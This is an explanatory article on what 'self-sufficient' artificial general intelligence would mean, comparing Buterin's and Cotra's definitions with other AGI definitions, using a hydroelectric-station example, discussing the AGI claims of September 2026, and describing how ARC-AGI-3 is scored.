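# Self-sufficient artificial general intelligence: judging whether cognition, data, embodiment and agency work together without people

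## What self-sufficient artificial general intelligence means

Self-sufficient artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that could keep running, repairing and replacing its own machinery if there were no people left to help it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad, human-level ability, though researchers disagree about how broad that ability must be and which humans it should be compared with. Self-sufficiency is a separate condition, because a program could match a good engineer or lawyer at all desk work and still stop running within days if the power company's staff stopped coming to work.

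Today's AI systems all rely on people. People mine the raw materials for computer chips, make the chips, construct the buildings that house them and replace parts that fail. People also decide what the systems are for. Much of the interest in whether AI could ever do without this help comes from writers who forecast AI progress or fear that humanity could lose control of it.

### The layers of the stack

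Engineers call a set of technologies a stack when it consists of layers that depend on other layers. A web page, for example, needs a browser, which needs an operating system, which needs a chip. "AGI stack" is a loose label, with no agreed author, for the layers of cognition, data, embodiment and agency that a self-sufficient system would combine. *AGI Systems*, a chapter in the textbook *Machine Learning Systems*, takes a similar view, treating AGI as a problem of systems integration and examining designs that coordinate many specialised components.

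Take a small hydroelectric station with a single turbine, and suppose that a machine has to run it and repair it.

Cognition is perception and reasoning. For example, a machine running a hydroelectric plant might find that a turbine bearing's temperature has risen gradually for a week while the river's level has not changed. It has to work out whether the bearing is wearing out or the thermometer is faulty, and what will happen to the turbine if it does nothing.

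Data are the records the machine learns from. Its own logs might reveal a pattern that isn't in any manual, such as this turbine running warm every spring when floods bring silt. The machine should also learn from tonight's repair so that it does the next one better.

Embodiment means having sensors and moving parts. The station needs thermometers, vibration gauges, and an arm that can close the sluice, lift the casing and replace the old bearing without scoring the shaft.

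Agency means choosing and carrying out a series of actions towards a goal. Here the goal is to keep the power on. The machine has to pick an hour of low demand for the shutdown, put the steps in order, start again when a bolt shears, and still be working towards the same goal six months later.

Without sensors, the machine has no data. Without data, it has to reason from the manual every time, and without agency, its arm sits idle. Even with all four layers, the machine in this example still depends on outside supply. The replacement bearing came from a factory and somebody delivered it, so without spare parts the machine can run the station only until the next bearing fails.

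### Models, agents and robots

In current systems, most of the cognition comes from language models. A language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a stretch of text. By doing this repeatedly, it produces answers, plans or computer code. Its output depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. In training, a computer runs the model on a huge number of examples and shifts the weights a little each time in the direction that would have given a better result. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so conversations don't change them. Because the weights are a computer file, a model is easy to copy, but every running copy needs chips and electricity.

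A model becomes part of an agent when other software, often called a harness, feeds it inputs, carries out the actions it selects and stores its notes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines AI agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act in some environment. An agent acts through software called tools, such as a web browser or the power station's sluice controls. Under this definition, a model that only answers a question about hot bearings is not an agent, but it is part of one if it can also close the sluice.

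Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the literature in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition of "AI agent". The leading companies also emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic describes them as language models that direct their own processes and use of tools.

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands, typically many times a second. Engineers programmed the movements of older factory robots in advance. Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a trained network that takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. The controller can be copied like any other file, but each robot has to be manufactured, which matters a good deal for self-sufficiency. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026)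 points out that this would still be true after a large leap in what robots can do.

### Two definitions

In a post on X, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defined AGI as AI powerful enough that, if all humans disappeared one day and the AI were in a robot body, it could continue civilisation on its own. Two English versions of the definition, in ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* and on Coinlive, differ slightly in wording but agree in substance. Buterin conceded that AGI in this sense would be very hard to measure. He thought the definition captured what many people have in mind when they contrast AGI with the AI they are used to, which is a shift from a tool that constantly needs human input to a self-sufficient form of life. He distinguished AGI from superintelligence, which he defined as the point where a human in the loop no longer adds to productivity, as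 has already happened in board games.

Ajeya Cotra is a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposed the milestone of a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This population includes the AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human dropped dead. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee discuss a shorter version, in which the AIs need no "cognitive or physical inputs from human labor" to keep growing in number.

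The two definitions are similar, as Cotra says, but a real system could pass one and fail the other. One reason is that Buterin describes a single AI with a robot body, while Cotra describes a population and its surroundings. Read literally, her definition does not require any one member to be general. One system might run lithography machines and another might repair turbines, as long as together they cover every necessary task. She does not expect this, because she thinks mining, construction and unforeseen repairs will require general-purpose robotics. Even so, examining a single model, however thoroughly, covers only part of what she defined.

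Growing also requires more than surviving. If a population has ten thousand robots and a fifth of them wear out each year, it must build two thousand a year to survive and more than that to grow. A similar calculation applies to chips, pumps and transformers, so even survival involves a kind of reproduction. Cotra's wording requires growth, up to hard physical limits. In her account, the AIs might make their early copies without new hardware, by compressing themselves into smaller models and fitting more of them on the machines they already had. After that, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and put up buildings and power plants. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how fast an automated economy could expand, likewise argues that once machines do the labour, growth depends on how quickly physical capital can reproduce itself.

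Buterin's phrase about continuing civilisation is looser on growth, since a steady state might satisfy it. But his test may be wider in scope, because civilisation includes many things that AIs would have no use for. In another post, which Coinlive reported, he warned of independent, self-replicating intelligent life, which is closer to Cotra's picture.

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra grades automation by how output would change if the humans left. In farming today it would fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters do nothing by themselves. Automation reaches "adequacy" when the loss first drops below 100%, so the machines can barely keep producing without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left, which is close to what Buterin calls superintelligence. Cotra applies the scale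 separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers the whole chain of chips, factories and power plants.

She writes that supremacy in production lies well past the point where AI is barely self-sufficient. Adequacy in production seems to fall slightly short of that point, because factories running at one per cent of their old output are adequate in her sense but may well make fewer chips than burn out.

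### Capability and deployment

The largest disagreement between the two definitions concerns hardware. Buterin's thought experiment supplies the robot body by stipulation and leaves open whether the AI could manage from there. Cotra counts only what is in place on the day the humans die. Her own example is power plants. If people had gone on building and maintaining them by hand, an AI that was perfectly able to do the work through robots might not get enough robots built before the grid failed. (She allows that it might find some creative way out.)

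She regards this dependence on deployment as "a feature rather than a bug". She argues that once AIs can handle every part of their own production, AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip-factory equipment will race to automate because it is faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, it already automates as much of its own research as it can, and AI companies could take over slower parts of the supply chain themselves. Anyone who expects a much longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future, and a good milestone should reveal such disagreements.

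There is also a more general argument for counting deployment, which is that practical results, such as a working power station, are hard to fake. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* argues for milestones based on real tasks with economic consequences, because a model can pass a bar exam by memorising large amounts of training material and still be unable to practise law.

The objection to Cotra's definition is that a capable system fails the test if nobody has deployed it. For example, the AI at the hydroelectric station might be able to do every repair, but the owner never installed the arm because the insurer insists on a human engineer. If the humans then vanished, the station would stop when the bearing failed. By Cotra's definition, the AI would not be self-sufficient, because of an insurance requirement rather than any flaw in its reasoning or skill. A reader who took "not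 self-sufficient" to mean "not capable" would be wrongly reassured.

Gaps of this kind are common. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework from ExxonMobil, grades what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do on separate five-step scales. It describes a data-engineering agent that the company deliberately allows to do less than it was assessed as able to do. Permission is not the only obstacle. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* lists three stages that follow a new capability: products that use it, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of whole organisations.

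Cotra's timeline of a couple of years looks most plausible for software and least plausible for mines and power lines. In his debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalled writing about sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later they had not, for reasons he could not fully name. His stronger objection is that firms will probably automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than a robot that can do everything. If he is right, a firm could win the race that Cotra describes, in commercial terms, while still relying on people at thousands of sites. Its AI would not be self-sufficient, because that requires automating the last one per cent too.

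Defining self-sufficiency by capability alone does not solve the problem, because what a system can do always depends on its equipment. Buterin does not say how many robot bodies the AI gets, or whether it inherits a working bearing factory. Capability is also hard to observe without deployment. Cotra says that the moment when AIs become able to run AI research will probably go unrecorded, since nobody would hand a research programme over to AIs that could barely run it. It seems best to judge separately whether a system could keep itself going with a stated stock of machines and whether it could do so with the machines it actually controls.

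### Four kinds of independence

"Autonomous" has several meanings in this field. In 2007, before the current systems existed, *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* distinguished organic autonomy, which is modelled on living things, social autonomy, which depends on power relations between agents, and decisional autonomy, which means making the choice. Judging self-sufficiency requires separating four abilities, because a system can have any of them without the others.

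The most familiar sense of self-sufficiency is working unattended. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. Their example is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. It has a lot of autonomy but very little power to act. A hydroelectric station with a simple automatic regulator can also run through the night on its own, and nobody would call it intelligent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adds that more autonomy always means less frequent or weaker human direction and oversight.

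Learning unaided is a separate ability. If the owner fits a new type of pump, a machine with this ability will master it from its own logs and trials, without an engineer to collect examples and retrain the model. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* reports one assessment that current systems fall short of this, because people still have to pose the problem, choose the model's design and prepare its training data. Lassiter and Bent list learning, autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions of agency.

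Self-sufficiency does not strictly require a system to choose its own purpose. On the permission scale of Zheng and colleagues, humans at the fourth level set goals and constraints but no longer watch the individual steps. At the fifth and highest level, agents make and carry out decisions across an organisation without human intervention, but they still follow policies that people have written. A system can therefore reach the top of this scale without ever having chosen a purpose. A population of machines could go on obeying an instruction to keep the turbines turning long after the people who gave it were dead, but it would need to set smaller goals along the way, such as finding a new source of steel when the old one runs out.

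Self-sufficient AI is named for the ability to sustain its own hardware, which is the ability that research on agents covers least. None of the five dimensions in Lassiter and Bent's survey includes it. An agent can work unattended for a month, learn from its mistakes and choose its own projects while running on rented chips that technicians maintain. Bacteria, by contrast, maintain and copy themselves with almost no reasoning. In practice, a self-sufficient AI would need the other abilities too, because machinery fails in ways that nobody planned for, and no person would be there to teach it what it lacked or tell it what to do next.

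Judging an actual system starts with choosing a definition, since the same machines can pass Buterin's test and fail Cotra's. The next step is to test each layer separately, because tests of reasoning, learning, robot skill and persistence are comparatively easy to run, and a clear failure that nothing else in the system can make up for is enough for a negative verdict. A system that passes them all may still fail where layers meet, so the parts also have to run together while someone counts how often people step in. The supply chain is checked after that, which for the power station includes the factory that makes the bearings and the mine that supplies the factory. Without all these steps, there is no firm basis for saying what the system implies for catastrophic risk, including the risk of human extinction.

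## Choosing a definition of AGI to judge by

Buterin and Cotra ask whether AI could carry on without people. Most other definitions of AGI compare a machine with a person, but they differ in what they compare. Some use the range of the machine's mental abilities, and others use the paid work it could do, how quickly it learns, or whether it could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held if AGI meant good performance on tasks, but it did not hold if AGI meant a human-like range of abilities, efficient learning or a high place on a scale of capability. The claim remained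 undecided under an economic definition, because settling it would take evidence of machines replacing workers. One person chose and scored these definitions, and Aguilera Briones asks others to repeat the work.

### Matching the human mind

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a 2007 book. Their book defines AGI as AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve ones they knew nothing about when they were created. This definition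 fits the machine at the hydroelectric station quite well, but it sets no threshold for "reasonable" or "variety", so nobody could use it to fail a system.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system counts as AGI if it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many mental tests and grouping the tests on which the same people did well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and his colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities for machines and gave each a weight of 10%, so a system that passes everything scores 100% and counts as AGI. They published scores for two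 of OpenAI's language models.

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
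| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored nearly full marks for what people learn at school, but nothing for adaptation, visual reasoning (such as recognising a rotated shape) or avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player works out a hidden rule from feedback alone. GPT-5 also failed every part of long-term memory storage, the ability that would let a system remember next week how its user wanted the accounts laid out.

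If an engineer fixed everything except memory storage, the score would rise to 90%, which sounds close to AGI. But at the power station, the machine would diagnose a worn bearing perfectly, replace it, and have no memory of the repair the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system at 90% with no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also describe workarounds that disguise such gaps, such as giving a model a huge quantity of notes at the start of each task. They argue that this fails when the work depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

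Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different kind of average. An ordinary average lets a strong area make up for a weak one, and Fourati replaces it with a family of averages:

score(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten areas, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak areas pull the result down harder. Take a system with only two abilities, scoring 90 and 10. Its ordinary average is 50, its geometric mean (the case p = 0, which has its own formula) is 30, and its harmonic mean (p = −1) is 18. Fourati averages the results across all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total above.)

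The direction of that change is more trustworthy than its size. A zero in any area makes the whole score zero once p reaches 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16% at p = 0. Using a number a thousand times smaller would halve that score without any change in GPT-5. Setting a minimum score for each area avoids this problem, because a system that misses any minimum fails.

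The score also leaves out physical ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities in one version of the human model, including smell, touch and motor skill, and notes that Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six physical or sensory ones. They did this to measure the mind rather than its sensors or moving parts. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives half of its generality measure to sensorimotor ability, so a perfect mind without a body would score 50%. Even that seems too high for the power station, because a machine that can't lift the casing hasn't done half of the repair.

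Hendrycks and colleagues treat independence as separate from AGI. They define "Self-Sustaining AI" as AI that can "autonomously operate indefinitely, acquire resources, and defend its existence", and say it could arrive before or after AGI. A score of 100% would therefore not show whether a system is self-sufficient.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a broader list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing the limits of one's own knowledge) and the executive functions that keep behaviour directed at a goal. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The list includes motor control under generation but leaves touch and smell for a later version. Burnell and colleagues want secret test questions, independent auditors, and a comparison group of adults with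 at least a secondary education. Each system would get a profile showing the percentage of those adults it outperforms in each faculty, and a score below the median in even one faculty would count as a significant weakness.

This comes closer to what is needed to judge self-sufficiency, because strong reasoning can't cancel out weak memory. But the paper profiles only three hypothetical systems. Good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still missing, according to the paper.

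### Doing paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Wages and prices already show which work people value, so they seem to offer a way to measure whether a system meets the definition. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a narrower test of the same kind, in which an AI is given $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. OpenAI and Microsoft had used a cruder version, according to reports that surfaced in 2024, treating AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues counter that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

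Economic definitions have two weaknesses. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) objects that they depend on deployment. Cotra's definition does. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that the list of jobs keeps growing, so nobody could finish the test.

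The word "most" makes the charter's definition a weak test of self-sufficiency. An AI that outperformed people at nine-tenths of all paid work would meet the definition, but the station would still close if the remaining tenth included replacing bearings. If Lee is right that firms will keep a person for the last few per cent of each job, OpenAI could fairly announce AGI while every power plant kept its staff. The charter also doesn't specify whether paid work includes physical work. Morris and her co-authors suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

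### Learning something new

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks we should measure how efficiently a system learns, not how well it performs. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. Imagine two machines that run the hydroelectric station equally well. One trained on a million hours of records from nearly identical stations, and the other learned from the manual and a week of watching. A performance test would give them the same mark, but Chollet would call the second machine far more intelligent.

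His tests follow from this. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. ARC Prize, which runs the test, counts actions as well as solutions to measure how efficiently the system learns. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, OpenAI's newest flagship, needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

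Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, proposes a similar but more ambitious standard, that an AGI should be an artificial scientist. This would suit a population of machines that has to discover why its silicon wafers keep cracking, but it is hardly easier to test whether a machine is a scientist than whether it is intelligent.

Goldfeder and colleagues emphasize that learning speed gives evaluators something definite to measure on any new task. But learning speed has no natural pass mark, and a benchmark covers only a small part of what there is to learn. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, an expert named Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but leaves out many other aspects of AGI. A system could also master a game in one session and retain none of it, in which case it would have to relearn the station's turbine after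 every restart.

### Grading by level

Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that treating AGI as a single endpoint was a mistake. They instead grade systems on performance and generality. A general system at Level 1, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. At Level 2, "Competent", it matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. In 2023 the team placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1 and wrote that no public system had reached Level 2. They think that most older ideas of AGI correspond to "Competent" and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to "Virtuoso".

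The phrase "skilled adults" is useful because it limits the comparison to people who have the skill being tested. A system is competent at writing English only if it matches the median person who is literate and fluent in English, and competent at turbine repair only if it matches the median turbine fitter. A typical adult with a secondary education has never worked on a turbine, so a machine could do very well against Burnell's comparison group and still be worse at the job than any fitter.

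The same paper rates autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully independent agent. Lassiter and Bent note that Morris and her co-authors expect autonomy to rise as systems become more capable, whereas Feng and colleagues let a developer choose it freely. Either way, the scale describes who leads when a person and a machine work together, but not who maintains the hardware.

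Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that the framework doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to set the human benchmarks. Without those details, two fair-minded evaluators could put the same system at different levels.

Two other graded scales include independence at the top. In *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), the highest level is a system that can improve itself towards a given goal without any human intervention. The level called "Full AGI" in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a system to sustain both its own maintenance and its own expansion. This sounds like Cotra's milestone but may be weaker, because the level below it defines expansion as mastering a new family of software tools, which software can do while its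 hardware wears out.

### How the body dropped out and came back

Early ideas of a thinking machine included manual work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. The coffee test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen and the filters, recognise an unfamiliar coffee maker and avoid breaking the mugs.

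Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American how common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world. The term became popular around 2000 among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. Projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue could beat a world champion but do nothing else, and these researchers wanted to return to the original aim of a broadly capable, humanlike machine. But robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, as Moravec's paradox would predict. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* gives much the same account.

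By 2023 Morris and colleagues were leaving out physical ability on principle, holding that it makes a system more general but is not a requirement for AGI. There is a respectable argument for this, although it also drops a requirement that the field keeps failing to meet. An engineer who loses the use of her hands is no less intelligent, and she can still run the station by telling other people what to do. A self-sufficient AI would have no people to tell, which is why Buterin's and Cotra's definitions bring back the physical requirement.

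A few definitions of AGI still require physical ability. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a question on when the "first general AI system" will arrive. One condition is a robotics test in which the system must assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, has proposed that an AGI should be able to work as a competent cook in any kitchen.

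Physical tests are hard to pass by memorising, but each covers very little. A company could train a robot in ten thousand kitchens until it made excellent coffee, and the robot might still be unable to operate a sluice gate. Morris and her co-authors say that failing some of Marcus's tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but passing them may not show that it is one.

### The claims of September 2026

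OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said that he personally thought AGI was already here. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived." Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

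AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) agreed that neither man had named a definition or a test. The society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It found evidence in several areas, including reasoning, software engineering and computer use, but Astra had never been tested on other proposed aspects of general intelligence. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Overall, it held that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

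Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more powerful internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The society notes that Astra cannot necessarily do alone what several systems can do together. That is a sound rule for judging a single model, but the wrong one for Cotra's milestone, which concerns what a whole population of AIs can do together.

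The evaluators disagreed even when they accepted the same results. ARC Prize, whose test supplied some of the most striking evidence, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Information Age quotes another critic, Johnson, who called the excitement misleading because it inferred a new era from particular tests. Forrester complained that independent critics keep shifting their standard towards superintelligence. It singled out Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, who had now switched to ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester's complaint about consistency is reasonable, but the Hendrycks definition requires a score of 100%, and its authors gave no score for Astra.

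The researchers in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagree even more. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago, with the first large language models. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that those models were already general because they could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, an early chatbot was general even though it wasn't very intelligent, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, says a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet first. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks creativity.

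They were all judging the same kind of machine, and each could reach his conclusion without questioning Astra's results. They disagreed about whether AGI requires breadth, efficient learning or creativity. Financial interests make that disagreement harder to settle. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition of AGI also decides when its arrival can be announced, which can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. Brockman's company sells the model, and Huang's sells the chips that such models run on. These interests don't make them wrong, but they are a good reason to ask for a definition of AGI before anyone announces its arrival.

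### Whether "general" is the wrong goal

Some researchers would like to abandon the concept of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that people are not general either. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking, planning and recognising faces, and we don't notice what we are bad at. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player of all time, but programs that beat him easily are not very hard to write. On this argument, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it, and a definition that treats human ability as "general" is circular.

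The paper also draws on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method works best on every problem. A system with limited energy will therefore do better by concentrating it on a few tasks than by spreading it across all of them. The paper proposes a different goal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do and can also fill gaps where we have no ability.

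Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They accept that no mind does everything well, but argue that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and his co-authors answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that with real limits humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

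The objection from Goldfeder and his co-authors is stronger against the word "general" than against the standards that researchers attach to it. Human ability does cover a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but the definitions of Hendrycks and Morris refer only to what people can do. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that matches people at a long but finite list of human tasks. Goldfeder and his co-authors also call Morris's definition unfeasible for any system with finite resources, which seems too strong because the human workforce already performs those tasks with finite resources.

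Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects on different grounds. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. She argues that mental abilities can work against each other. Young children learn quickly because their minds are flexible and changing, but the same flexibility makes them poor long-term planners. The usual evidence for general intelligence is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But that pattern describes differences between people and may not hold for machines. GPT-5, for example, gets full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory, a combination no schoolchild has.

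Self-sufficiency holds up fairly well against these objections. A population of AIs could avoid Gopnik's trade-off by having some systems learn and others plan, and Cotra's wording allows every AI in it to be a specialist. Self-sufficiency also makes the word "important" in Goldfeder's proposal less vague, because it then means whatever keeps the chips, robots and power stations running.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) find the term AGI "not very useful" for policy, because a system could threaten national security while being unable to fold clothes. They would rather track particular dangerous abilities, such as advanced cyberattacks, expert virology and fully automated AI research. This practical conclusion is hard to fault, and the ability to keep operating without people could be tracked in the same way.

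For this purpose, it is most useful to combine parts of the existing definitions. Hendrycks and Burnell list the mental abilities to check, each of which must meet a minimum of its own, without averaging. Morris provides the right comparison, which is the skilled worker who does the job now. Chollet's tests show whether a system can cope with something new, and the physical tests show whether it can act on what it has learned. Only Buterin and Cotra cover supply and upkeep. In the table below, "undecided" means that the definition has no agreed pass mark or that nobody has published the necessary results.

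| Definition | Do today's systems meet it? | Needs a body? | Needs lasting memory? | Needs independence from people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: breadth | Yes | No | No | No |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Undecided | No | Probably, to learn new kinds of problem | Partly ("autonomous self-control") |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% score | GPT-5 fails; undecided for newer models | No | Yes | No |
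| Burnell and colleagues: profile of ten faculties | Undecided | Partly (motor control) | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | Unclear | Not stated | Partly ("highly autonomous") |
| Chollet: efficient learning | Undecided | No | Not stated | No |
| Morris and colleagues: "Emerging" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Morris and colleagues: "Competent" | Undecided | No | Partly (learning new skills) | No, autonomy has its own scale |
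| Coffee test; Metaculus's robotics condition | A language model alone fails; robots need their own tests | Yes | No | Only during the task |
| Buterin: continuing civilisation | No | Yes | In practice | Yes |
| Cotra: self-sufficient population | No | Yes | In practice | Yes |

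## Testing reasoning and perception in unfamiliar settings

A machine trained on enough manuals could deal with most faults at a hydroelectric station, because the manuals cover them. A fault that the machine's makers never thought of is harder for the cognition layer. The machine would have to diagnose it from gauge readings and camera images, with nobody there to explain what was wrong. A test of this ability needs problems the makers haven't seen, and it should give the system something to observe instead of a written question. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 along these lines.

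### A game without instructions

Each environment in the ARC-AGI-3 test is a small puzzle game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. In one game, tu93, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, sets a minimum of six levels per game. The first level is easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

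Nobody tells the player what the goal is or what the keys do. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the player must even discover which object it controls. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to submit a move. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and their designers avoided conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only the basic expectations that psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals.

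ARC Prize has published 25 of the 135 games, keeps 55 fully private for its competition, and uses the other 55, the "semi-private" set, to test companies' models. The scores below come from the semi-private set unless stated otherwise. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games should help less.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the system takes a actions, then

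level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game, the first level counts for 1/21 of the score and the last for 6/21. A system that finishes only the first five levels can get at most 15/21, or 71%, however few actions it takes. The overall score is the average across games.

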